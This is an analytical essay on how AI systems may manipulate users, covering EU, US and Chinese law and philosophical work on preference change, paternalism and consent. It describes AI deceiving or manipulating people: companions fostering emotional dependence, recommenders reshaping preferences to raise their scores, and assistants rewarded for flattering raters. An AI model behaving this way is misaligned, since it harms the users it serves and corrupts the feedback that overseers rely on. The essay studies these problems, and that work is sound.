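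Whether the European Commission considers a system exploitative also depends on what the company knew. If biased training data unintentionally make a system harm poor users more, the Commission would not automatically call that exploitation. It would if the company knew that the system was unlawfully discriminating against them and likely to cause significant harm, and did nothing to correct it. This gives companies a reason to fix the problems their audits find, but also a reason not to audit. The guidelines weaken the reason not to audit somewhat, because harm is assessed partly by what a company could reasonably have foreseen.

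### Data that advertisers may not use

Some EU rules forbid a system to use certain data, whether or not the use causes harm. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses the special categories of data in EU data protection law, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 28 bars platforms from using any personal data to profile a user for advertising when they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

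The EU's political advertising regulation goes further. According to the European Commission's summary, online political advertisers may not profile people using special categories of personal data, or target anyone at least a year below voting age. They may use other personal data for targeting only if they collected it from the person and have their explicit consent.

These are bans on reading certain data, and they come closer than anything else in these laws to the ideal of a list. An inspector can check which data a company used to choose an advertisement without proving that the advertisement changed anybody's mind or harmed them. But these bans also stop well-meant uses, such as a clinic using a platform's records of who has depression to offer those people free treatment.

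The bans also cover only advertising. Ruth's feed may not use a diagnosis of insomnia to choose which mattress advertisement to show her, but the same articles do not stop it from using the diagnosis to choose her next video. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the feed has no diagnosis and has only a record that she is awake at two every morning. An assistant that gives its own unpaid opinion about an election isn't placing a political advertisement. Debt and loneliness are not sensitive data under any of these rules.

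### American laws on companion chatbots

In the US, state legislators have focused on companion chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), traces the first such law to New York in 2025. That law requires companies that run AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. California followed the same year with SB 243, which requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also disclose that it isn't human, suggest a break every three hours and avoid sexually explicit material.

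State legislators introduced around 100 more chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by August. Most of the proposals resemble California's. They tend to protect people in crisis and to keep users from being misled about what they are talking to. For example, a chatbot must regularly say that it is not human and may not pose as a licensed medical professional. For minors, many bills also limit manipulative design and unpredictable rewards, which keep people coming back.

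Most of these bills exempt customer-service bots and internal business tools. Ruth has confided in her assistant for months, but it started out as a shopping tool, so its owner might well claim an exemption. JCOTS argues that lawmakers should stop distinguishing "companions" from other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same underlying technology and design. As one alternative, it proposes exempting products based on what they can't do. A chatbot that cuts off conversations after three hours, or keeps no memory between them, could face lighter rules whatever its owner calls it.

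Protecting minors also requires companies to find out which users are minors, so a law meant to protect a feature such as age can cause more companies to collect it. JCOTS warns that some bills would require age checks without specifying a method, and may lead companies to gather more data on children.

Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026, though the House had approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act. The bill would ban using minors' data for targeted advertising and require chatbots to remind minors to take breaks.

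In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion service Character.AI, over what it called deceptive and addictive design aimed at minors. Pennsylvania's medical board sued the same company in May over a chatbot named Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. In June Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that its promotion of ChatGPT led consumers to believe the chatbot had clinical expertise. The Florida and Pennsylvania cases rely on established rules about deceptive trade and the practice of medicine, so the states could bring them without a new list of prohibitions. JCOTS expects the newer laws to be hard to enforce, partly because attorneys general are short of staff and have many other consumer problems to handle.

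### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules come closest to making emotional dependence itself a protected variable. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that simulate a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. It also may not use emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate interests. In the firm's summary, this last prohibition does not require significant harm, so the airline customer's loss of $270 might be enough.

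Minors and older users get more protection. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Providers must give older users safety warnings and guidance on healthy use. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people.

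To comply with these rules, a provider has to monitor its users closely. It must notice extreme distress and signs of dependence, and respond with calming content, pop-up reminders or, when someone's life is at risk, a call to an emergency contact. The provider may not train models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent, and it generally may not share conversations with third parties unless the user explicitly agrees. Requiring monitoring for safety while restricting other uses of the data seems sensible, but an inspector would have to follow the data through the whole company to check compliance.

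The maximum fine is only about $30,000, even when a violation endangers life and has harmful consequences. That is a tiny fraction of the maximum under the AI Act. Authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop offering the service, which would matter much more to a large company. On the day the rules took effect, Xinhua reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's main AI platforms, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features. It gave no reason.

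The laws restrict quite different things:

| Rule | Feature it protects | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Ability to make an informed decision | Working through it or changing it, if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation | Reading it in order to exploit it, if significant harm is likely |
| Digital Services Act, advertising rules | Health, religion and similar data; all of a minor's data | Reading it to choose advertisements |
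| Political advertising regulation | The same sensitive data; other personal data without consent | Reading it to target political messages |
| California's SB 243 | Mainly a minor's belief about whether the chatbot is human | Changing it by leaving the minor misinformed |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Emotional dependence, real relationships | Changing them; providers must read signs of dependence |

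### Grief and other passing states

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object to listing vulnerable groups at all. They argue that no list can be complete, because there is always another group with a good claim to be on it. They also point out that a person's vulnerability changes over time, for example after a divorce or a diagnosis, and that labelling people as vulnerable can stigmatise them and give others an excuse to overrule them.

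Their example is a woman of 78 who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for her husband. It is unclear which group's rules should apply to her. Her age puts her on the AI Act's list, even if a system is exploiting her grief instead. A widower of 40 in the same state would not be on it, since anyone can be bereaved and the Commission's reason for excluding loneliness seems to apply equally to grief. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, similarly find China's standard for identifying vulnerable groups too one-dimensional and would add a person's mental state to it.

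The objection is a good one, but it has less practical effect in the EU than it seems to. The widower can still rely on the ban on manipulative techniques, which the guidelines expressly allow to cover weaknesses outside the listed groups. The main difference is that somebody must show that a manipulative or deceptive technique impaired his ability to make an informed decision. That could be difficult if he understood exactly what he was buying and bought it because a chatbot spoke to him in his late wife's manner, so being left off the list could decide his case.

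Xu and colleagues would have systems respond to situations instead. A chatbot might notice that a user is distressed when it is unavailable, or mentions fewer and fewer other people, and become calmer and less intimate in response. It should infer no more than it needs and discard its assessment once the situation ends. This approach would cover the widower, but it would lose much of the appeal of lists, because developers could no longer know in advance what was off-limits. The system would also have to watch continually for the same signs of weakness that a manipulative system would look for. Xu and colleagues keep group membership as a starting assumption, especially for children, because a chatbot may be shaping what a child expects from relationships without any sign of it in the conversation.

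### Harm that falls below the threshold

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, criticizes the requirement of significant harm for a different reason. He worries about chatbots that worsen a person's mental state through months of conversations that each seem insignificant. He discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after about six weeks of talking to a chatbot called Eliza. The man was already in despair, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. Krook also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI would help much, since they can become attached to it anyway.

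The guidelines partly address his point, because they recognise that psychological harm can build up over time and allow an authority to act when significant harm is reasonably likely, without waiting for it to happen. The authority could therefore compare thousands of users who had a clingy version of a chatbot with thousands who had a plainer one, and would not need to explain why one person became ill. But the company would have to run that experiment or share the data. In Ruth's case, the company could point to her debts, her job and the move to a new city, because the European Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a company could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

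The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective. A defender could reply that a fine of 7% of worldwide turnover should be hard to incur, and that other laws cover less serious cases. EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so an authority could pursue the airline voucher as an unfair commercial practice.

But consumer law applies only to commercial dealings, and plenty of influence involves no sale. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of automated profiling for political targeting, which could affect citizens significantly without doing them significant harm. The AI Act's idea of distortion covers how people form opinions, so an assistant that gradually changed Ruth's political views by manipulative means could meet the distortion condition. But if she ended up content with her new views, an authority would struggle to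 say how they had harmed her.

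## Changing what the user values or prefers

If an AI has changed Ruth's political views and she is content with the new ones, asking her won't reveal any harm, because her answer will reflect the views the AI gave her. Some researchers therefore want to protect users' values and preferences in their own right, as the standard by which anyone judges whether a system serves its user. Ruth can object if the assistant adds to her debt, but if it changes what she wants, it may also change what she would object to.

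A feed that makes Ruth easier to please can therefore look successful without serving her any better. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that this is hard to detect. When the score improves, the system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed by themselves, or the system may have led them to behave in ways that raise its score.

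### Causing change and preventing it

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI can cause illegitimate changes in people's values and can also prevent legitimate ones. Forbidding systems to change anyone's preferences would be the simplest protection against the first problem, but it would not address the second.

She calls a change in values "legitimate" if it happened in the right way, much as a government is legitimate if it came to power in the right way. Whether the new values are good is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because people whose values have changed will also judge the change differently than they would have before.

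Ammann's examples all end with somebody loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens closely for several weeks and slowly comes to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Ammann judges such cases by how far the person determined the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point. The cult's methods largely took that ability away from Elsa, even if she freely chose to attend the first few meetings.

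Finley's case is harder to judge. A recommender keeps offering Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it. Finley never set out to like jazz, the company's commercial interests shaped the selection, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing. But this is far from what the cult did to Elsa, and Ammann calls the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Most of what a feed does to Ruth resembles Finley's case, so the test is least clear where a developer most needs it. The part of the test about changing course is easier to apply. A feed could show Ruth how her viewing has changed since last spring and let her go back to her earlier recommendations.

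One objection is that people can choose every step of a change and still end up with values they would have rejected at the start. Suppose someone is offered a series of pills, each of which comes with a million dollars and makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept, and clicks on a feed can work in a similar way.

Another objection is that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't stop it halfway. For example, someone might check into a clinic knowing they can't leave for a month. Ammann finds such cases somewhat persuasive, but she is wary of appealing to what a person would approve of in ideal circumstances, since nobody knows what that is and there may be several answers. She accepts that her test will sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful.

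A sceptic might also deny that basic values ever change. On this view, a man who comes to love poetry has only found a new source of pleasure, and he valued pleasure all along. Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper value to explain away a change, so the theory would fit anything that happened.

### Why freezing preferences fails

People's preferences change a great deal without AI influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence of this from psychology and economics. Adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and to their peers' approval, while older adults care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. Choosing can itself change preferences, since people often come to like an option more once they have picked it, particularly if they were unsure beforehand.

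It would be absurd for a system to hold adults to the tastes they had at 16, and keeping a heavy drinker's preferences unchanged would mean preserving the craving for alcohol too. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences from how they would have developed without its intervention. They concede that this baseline is inadequate for addiction, where people may need intervention to preserve their agency.

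A system can also prevent a change in values without resisting it. In another of Ammann's examples, George asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby, and it bases its suggestions on values he already has. He likes the hobbies it suggests but misses others he might have learned to like. An assistant might even narrow a person's tastes. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes a hypothetical assistant that improves its performance by getting its user to always ask for burger and fries.

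A reply to that post argues that recommenders don't always benefit from making people predictable. Most recommenders pick whatever is most likely to get a click now, and clickbait can make people harder to predict later. The reply adds that the problem would remain even if companies were completely benevolent, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate.

Following the user's latest preferences doesn't solve the problem either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral choices drift over time. An AI should arguably ignore the change if the person has stopped weighing all the information, but it should follow the change if the person has worked out what they think. A developer who sees only the person's answers may not be able to tell which has happened.

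### Whose preferences count, and when

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, wrote the problem down mathematically. AI training usually assumes one fixed reward function that rates everything that happens. They let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person rates things. An action can change the world, θ, or both:

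> (world, θ) and action → (new world, new θ)
>
> reward = R_θ(world, action, new world)

In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, a person can rate the same event high in one state and low in another. If a single policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is best by the ratings of every state the person could reach, there is no conflict to resolve. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which state's ratings count.

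Here is a small example with invented numbers. Left alone, Ruth would spend her evenings looking for company. Her assistant can leave her to it or fill those evenings with conversation. At the start, she would rate a month of looking for company at 5 and a month of chatting at 1. After one month of nightly chats her ratings would be 2 and 8. The assistant picks one plan for three months, and each month Ruth rates it as she then feels:

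> leave her alone: 5 + 5 + 5 = 15
>
> chat: 1 + 8 + 8 = 17

Chatting wins, but only because it changes her. By the standard she started with, it loses by 15 to 3. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Whose ratings count | Plan chosen for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is each month | Chat, 17 to 15 | Rewards changing her if later ratings rise enough |
| Ruth as she is at the end | Chat, 24 to 15 | Ignores any earlier objections |
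| Ruth as she is at the start | Leave, 15 to 3 | Can lock her into old preferences |
| Ruth as she would have become without the assistant | Leave, 15 to 3 | Gives up on helping her develop any better than that |
| Ruth as she is each month, if her preferences develop as they would have anyway | Leave | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Ruth this month, with no planning ahead | Leave, 5 to 1 | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the system less capable |
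| One version of Ruth that the designer thinks correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| Every version of Ruth, each with a veto | Leave | Often permits only doing nothing |

The two objectives that favour chatting resemble methods already in use. Recommenders trained on long-run engagement count each click according to the user's preferences when she clicks. Assistants trained on people's comparisons of finished answers come closer to using the final ratings, which can reward a model for flattering the rater or hiding information.

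A shorter planning horizon would protect Ruth in this example. Over two months, chatting scores 9 and leaving her alone scores 10, so the assistant gains by changing her only if it plans at least three months ahead. But a system with a short horizon can also overlook later damage. Clickbait gets the most clicks today but loses the user's trust later, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

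Carroll and colleagues show that judging an AI system by the user's starting preferences can go badly wrong, even though the system gets no credit for satisfying preferences it created. In one example, Bob would rate conspiracy videos at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterwards. If a developer first collects his ratings when he already believes the conspiracies, the system scores highest by keeping him that way, and by pulling him back if he ever recovers. In another, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system judged by his original ambition would make him a poet and then keep him one.

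The veto rule, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It excludes any plan that some version of the person would rate below having the system do nothing. From the plans that remain, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. In Ruth's case, the starting version vetoes chatting. The later version would have rated three months of chatting at 24 and three months alone at 6, but she can only veto plans, not overrule a veto. Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that it can be very conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, developers might reconsider whether to build the system.

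The same numbers can fit a different story, in which the assistant can either leave Ruth to her videos or get her to go to choir practice. At first she would rate the videos 5 and the choir 1, but after a month of singing she would rate them 2 and 8. Most people would now want the assistant to encourage her, and would find the veto frustrating. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose influence problem can look benign under a different story. We therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether a change is legitimate.

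### Approval afterwards

One test is to ask Ruth whether she is glad she changed. Kanwal and Tran include a similar test among five limits on AI influence, which judges how a person has changed by the preferences they end up with. If this were the only test, the most thorough manipulation would pass. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

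Xu and colleagues similarly warn that a user who has gradually handed over her judgement may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. They would check whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed. Experimental evidence also suggests that people's impressions are a poor guide to how much an adviser influences them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser moved participants' rankings further towards its recommendations when it used their personal context, though it offered no new evidence. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not change how trustworthy or competent they thought the adviser was.

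Ruth's opinion afterwards is still useful, but only if she regrets the change. Wishing it had never happened, even though she now has the new preferences, is fairly strong evidence against it.

### Approval beforehand

Ashton and Franklin would ask people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. Methods that penalise a recommender for shifting preferences, such as the one in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), can't by themselves distinguish a shift the user would welcome from an unwelcome one.

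People also have preferences about how they change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these "preference-change preferences". Ruth might be happy if reading and long walks led her to enjoy being alone, but not if a feed designed to keep her watching did.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how a video would change Ruth, it could ask her permission before showing it. Film ratings already warn people about a film's content in a similar way. A recommender could also show Ruth the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her correct them. That seems practical now, while predicting how one video will change one person is much harder.

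Requiring prior approval would also block some good changes. Daniel had only an inkling of what he might find in jazz, and many people couldn't give an informed answer about becoming a parent. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could also get around the requirement by changing the user's meta-preferences first and then changing her preferences with her approval. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable, since a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But that stability would only slow the system down. A developer could record Ruth's meta-preferences once and hold the system to them, but she would then be stuck with them, much as Bob was stuck with his conspiracies.

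A common philosophical answer is to ask what Ruth would want with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and would not want a calm, well-informed version of themselves to overrule those preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that a person's informed preferences can also change. The Ruth who looks for company and the Ruth who chats every night could each know all the facts about the other's life and still disagree.

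### Explanation and manipulation

Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, has argued that developers can't define manipulation first and leave human values for later. Suppose an AI with good intentions knows more than Ruth and wants to explain her debts to her. It will simplify, leave things out and stress whatever helps her understand. A skilled manipulator does the same. Requiring truthfulness doesn't distinguish the AI from the manipulator, because a manipulator can mislead Ruth with true statements, and even with the whole truth by choosing the order.

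The remaining test seems to be whether Ruth understands her situation better at the end. But understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding the AI for it makes her mental state a target, which the rule against manipulation was meant to avoid. Armstrong concluded that distinguishing manipulation from acceptable influence takes some knowledge of human values, but not complete knowledge. He still thought that developers could ban extreme practices, and that an AI with values close to ours would have less need to manipulate.

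One reply is that teachers also aim to produce a state of mind, and they measure understanding reasonably well. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that anyone who judges between those groups and the school relies partly on their own values.

Using understanding as the test also has a problem. Suppose Ruth expects 10 units of enjoyment from a pottery class and 20 from a choir, but would actually get 5 and 7. The assistant gives her accurate reports about the choir and none about pottery. She lowers her estimate for the choir to 7, so she picks pottery and gets 5. Her beliefs are more accurate, but they led her to choose the class she enjoys less. Still, such cases show only that simple definitions of understanding fail, and a better one may exist.

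*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews later attempts to protect people's values from AI influence and finds none adequate for very capable AI. One attempt compares what a person wants with what they would have wanted had the AI done nothing, but an AI can change what people want just by telling them facts. Its proposer replied that he wants to protect only ultimate values, so an AI could still tell someone that a shop is closed. Another attempt makes the AI indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. The post grants that this fits common sense well, but argues that an adviser indifferent to whether people understand will explain difficult things badly.

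Developers could instead have people label conversations as advice or manipulation, and train systems on those labels. The risk, according to the post, is that an AI could gradually shift the labellers' own standards. This risk is smaller for an assistant like Ruth's, because the labellers don't have to be its users, but it may be hard to find people whom no feed has influenced.

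## Whether the wrong lies in the feature used or in whose interests are served

The views so far would each protect some feature of Ruth, such as her reasoning, her trust or her values. On a rival view, no feature of a user is off-limits in itself, and a system may act on anything about Ruth as long as doing so serves her interests.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this view. An AI agent that nudges someone to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk may be supporting her interests. The same nudge may be exploitative manipulation if the agent sends it mainly to satisfy an insurer's requirements.

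### The same nudge for two reasons

Suppose Ruth's watch could send either nudge. Both use the same wording and the same heart-rate data, and both get her to stand up. A rule that protected her health data, or her habit of obeying her watch, would treat them alike. But the agents behind them would act differently when her interests and the insurer's diverge. If she sprains an ankle, an agent that works for her health stops telling her to stand, while one that works for the insurer continues until she meets her quota.

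Someone who objects to hidden influence could also condemn the insurer's nudge, because Ruth doesn't know whose interests it serves. But even if the watch told her, she could fairly complain that an agent she bought to look after her was working for somebody else. Besides interests, Jenkins and colleagues consider what the user understands and whether the nudge preserves her ability to choose.

The interest-based view explains some earlier cases well. The voucher pitch didn't serve the airline's customer, while the advice against paying for a seat did. The view also needs no special exception for a feed that detects Ruth's loneliness and recommends a choir.

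In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) imagines a manipulator who cares only about the people he manipulates, has all the knowledge he needs and never makes mistakes. Anyone who judges actions purely by how well people's lives go should celebrate this manipulator, although any distress people felt at being manipulated would count against him. On this reasoning, the ordinary rule against manipulation is a rule of thumb. It works because real manipulators are usually selfish or ignorant, and someone who cared about Ruth's interests could normally just persuade her.

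Noggle's idea is that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals. Anne Barnhill narrows this to influence that makes them fall short in ways that typically aren't in their self-interest, or probably aren't in that context. Sunstein objects that a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car they end up enjoying.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. She also denies that the wrong lies in what manipulation does to a person's reasoning, but she explains it by rights rather than interests. A developer who followed her would need a list of rights instead of a list of features. To defend this view, she has to show that every clearly wrongful case infringes a right that people have independent reason to believe in.

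### Paternalism

The main objection to the interest-based view is that it permits paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines this as interfering with someone against their will on the grounds that they will be better off or safer. If a system may use any feature of Ruth to influence her as long as doing so serves her interests, it has to judge what is good for her, and it may be wrong.

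Suppose her employer puts $100 of each worker's pay into a savings plan by default, and the plan earns 5% a year. This helps most of her colleagues, who would otherwise spend the money. But Ruth's credit cards charge 22%, so she would do better to pay them off:

> cost to Ruth over a year = $22 in card interest − $5 earned = $17

If the employer added $50 to each $100, the plan would be the better choice even for her. Whoever sets the default needs to know about her cards, the employer's contribution, and whether she is about to change jobs. Sunstein traces this objection to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who thought outsiders rarely know enough about a person's situation and tastes to choose for them.

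An AI assistant may know much more than an employer. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that AI-powered "choice engines" could make up for consumers' biases and lack of information while preserving their autonomy. Sunstein wants them to leave people a lot of freedom because different consumers care about different things. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) adds that such engines can also respect people's dignity.

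The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. If people should be free to choose because they know their own interests best, a machine that knows those interests better takes away the reason for their freedom. This is a good reply to the argument from knowledge, but there are other arguments for letting people choose. Ruth might want to choose her own savings plan even if she expected to choose slightly worse than the machine would.

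Personalisation would also make differences between people much less of a reason to leave them free, because a system that knew each user well could fit its coercion to each of them. According to *Paternalism After Behavioral Economics*, nudges often have an advantage over coercion when people differ, and the case for coercion gets stronger when most of them make mistakes.

Someone also has to decide what counts as Ruth's good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates, but doesn't settle which of them has the standing to decide. In practice the company that trains the system often decides, and it is likely to use whatever measure it already has, such as user approval, which is a poor one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, got thumbs-up ratings more often than the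 baseline when they had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. The paper adds that this could reflect a real wish to defer to the assistant, so the ratings don't prove that those users were worse off.

Supporters of the view can reduce the paternalism by tying Ruth's interests to aims she has stated. She asked her assistant to help cut her monthly payments, so it can judge the sleep-coaching subscription against that request without a theory of the good life. But a system could then look helpful by changing her aims, so a developer would have to protect her aims from the system, which brings back a protected variable.

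A developer could also judge influence only by who gains from it. This would rule out the insurer's nudge and the commission on mattresses without anyone having to decide whether standing up or buying a mattress was good for Ruth. But it would not rule out interference by a system that has no sponsor and is meant to help.

### Eight cases

In the first case, a chart truthfully shows Ruth how long her debt will last, and it alarms her. In the second, she takes her assistant's advice on a phone charger without checking it. The third is the savings default. In the fourth, she agrees to language lessons that use subliminal cues.

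The other four involve hidden techniques or a user's emotions. A chatbot uses hidden techniques to help people stop smoking. A music service infers listeners' moods and picks songs to match. A shop secretly tracks Ruth's emotions and raises a price when she is too upset to judge the deal carefully. An AI companion tells her how lonely it will be without her, so that she stays in and keeps chatting.

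| Case | Reasoning | Mistakes | Undue influence | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Values | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, relevant fear appeal | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Advice accepted on trust | Disputed | Allowed if the advice is right | Suspect if the adviser gains from a large sale | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the advice is good |
| Savings default | Disputed | Allowed if people would choose it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed for most, barred for Ruth |
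| Subliminal lessons with consent | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if they work |
| Hidden help to stop smoking | Barred | Allowed if it creates no false belief or misplaced fear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the smoker wants to quit | Allowed |
| Music matched to mood | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless it narrows tastes | Allowed |
| Higher price at a weak moment | Barred | Barred | No claim without trust or pressure | Barred if significant harm is likely | Allowed | Barred |
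| Companion playing on loneliness | Disputed | Barred | No claim without a sale or gift | Barred if significant harm is likely | Barred if it weakens her wish for company | Barred |

Most disputes in the reasoning column come from differences between its versions. The companion hides nothing, so it passes on Susser and colleagues' account, but it fails on Klenk's if it would have used the same line on someone with no reason to stay. In the milder case of music, Klenk's definition covers attempts to make people feel something, whereas Sunstein doesn't count lifting someone's mood, for instance by taking them to lunch, as manipulation if there is no attempt to influence their choices.

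Sunstein thinks an official who hides nothing about the savings default isn't manipulating anyone, and points out that people do reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes the objection that people get their full choice back only by spending time on the form. The objection seems minor for a ten-minute form, but an assistant could set hundreds of defaults for Ruth in a year.

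Protecting values isn't enough, because the price rise makes Ruth pay more without changing what she wants.

### How the Commission's guidelines treat them

The European Commission discusses five of these cases in its guidelines on the AI Act, and its reasons vary. In paragraph 129 it contrasts two systems that read customers' emotions. One does so openly to improve the service, which the Commission calls persuasion. The other does so secretly, to offer products at higher prices when people are more likely to buy, which the Commission calls manipulation to the consumer's detriment. The contrast depends partly on secrecy and partly on whose interests the system serves, so a company can't use it to judge a system that goes wrong in only one of these ways, such as an assistant that openly raises its prices for upset customers.

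In paragraph 130, the European Commission says the language lessons aren't manipulative if the system works transparently and the user gives free and informed consent.

Paragraph 134 lists the chatbot, the music service and a companion as systems that fall outside the bans because they are unlikely to cause significant harm. The chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, and the Commission thinks the long-term benefits outweigh any stress this may cause. The music service infers users' moods and avoids playing too many depressing songs. The companion has a human-like design that makes it more appealing and engaging. It stays outside the bans only if it doesn't also manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency, and Ruth's companion might well fail that condition.

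The guidelines' statements about consent are hard to reconcile. For subliminal techniques in psychological treatment, the Commission expects the patient or a legal representative to consent explicitly. The stop-smoking chatbot example doesn't mention consent, although many people would regard help with an addiction as treatment. Consent makes the language lessons non-manipulative, while the chatbot may manipulate people and still be lawful because it is unlikely to harm them.

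### Whether consent cures hidden influence

Sunstein thinks consent can justify manipulation. He imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him quit. She respects his autonomy by doing what he asked, and if he is a good judge of his interests, she probably promotes his welfare too.

Telling people about a hidden technique is different from letting them choose it. Sunstein says that a cinema chain couldn't make subliminal advertising acceptable by announcing it, because customers could still reasonably object. Ruth's language course is easier to defend because she chose the technique as well as the course.

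It is harder to say how long her consent lasts. Jenkins and colleagues point out that most systems treat consent as a single event, which works badly for AI agents because they take many steps and people's circumstances change. Asking at every step would probably fail too, since people have learned from cookie banners to click without reading.

Evidence could therefore change the mind of someone who trusts consent. Researchers could ask learners a month into the course what they had agreed to, and check whether those who wanted to stop could. They could also test for effects that nobody agreed to, such as a fondness for the course's sponsors. If most learners had misunderstood the technique, that person should conclude that those learners hadn't really consented.

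But suppose the learners understood everything, could stop at any time and learned faster. Someone might still object that a person shouldn't let others train her without her awareness, even if she asks them to. Others would find it disrespectful to overrule her. Better data won't resolve their disagreement about whether respecting Ruth means respecting her decision or keeping her reasoning involved throughout.

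### Whether trust is a fault or a sound way to learn

If reasoning is what matters, unchecked trust looks risky, because Ruth would accept bad advice as readily as good advice. Yet people learn most of what they know from others and could check very little of it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) explains that researchers who study automation tell sound trust from unsound by asking whether people's reliance on a system matches what it can do.

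Suppose Ruth chooses a suitable charger 80% of the time by herself, and her assistant does so 95% of the time. She chooses a suitable loan 70% of the time, and the assistant does so 60% of the time.

> chargers: 95 − 80 = 15 more good choices in every 100 if she trusts it
>
> loans: 60 − 70 = 10 fewer good choices in every 100 if she trusts it

She has good reason to trust the assistant about chargers but not about loans. If she relies on it equally for both, the problem is that her trust doesn't vary with its skill. Prompting her to examine its loan advice might help, because *When History Overrides Intent* notes that such prompts can reduce overreliance.

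Figures like these should persuade many people who are wary of trust in general, and worry anyone who defends it without asking how good the adviser is. But they are averages over past advice, and a company could start taking commissions on chargers tomorrow. The law of undue influence addresses this risk by making the trusted party account for what it gains.

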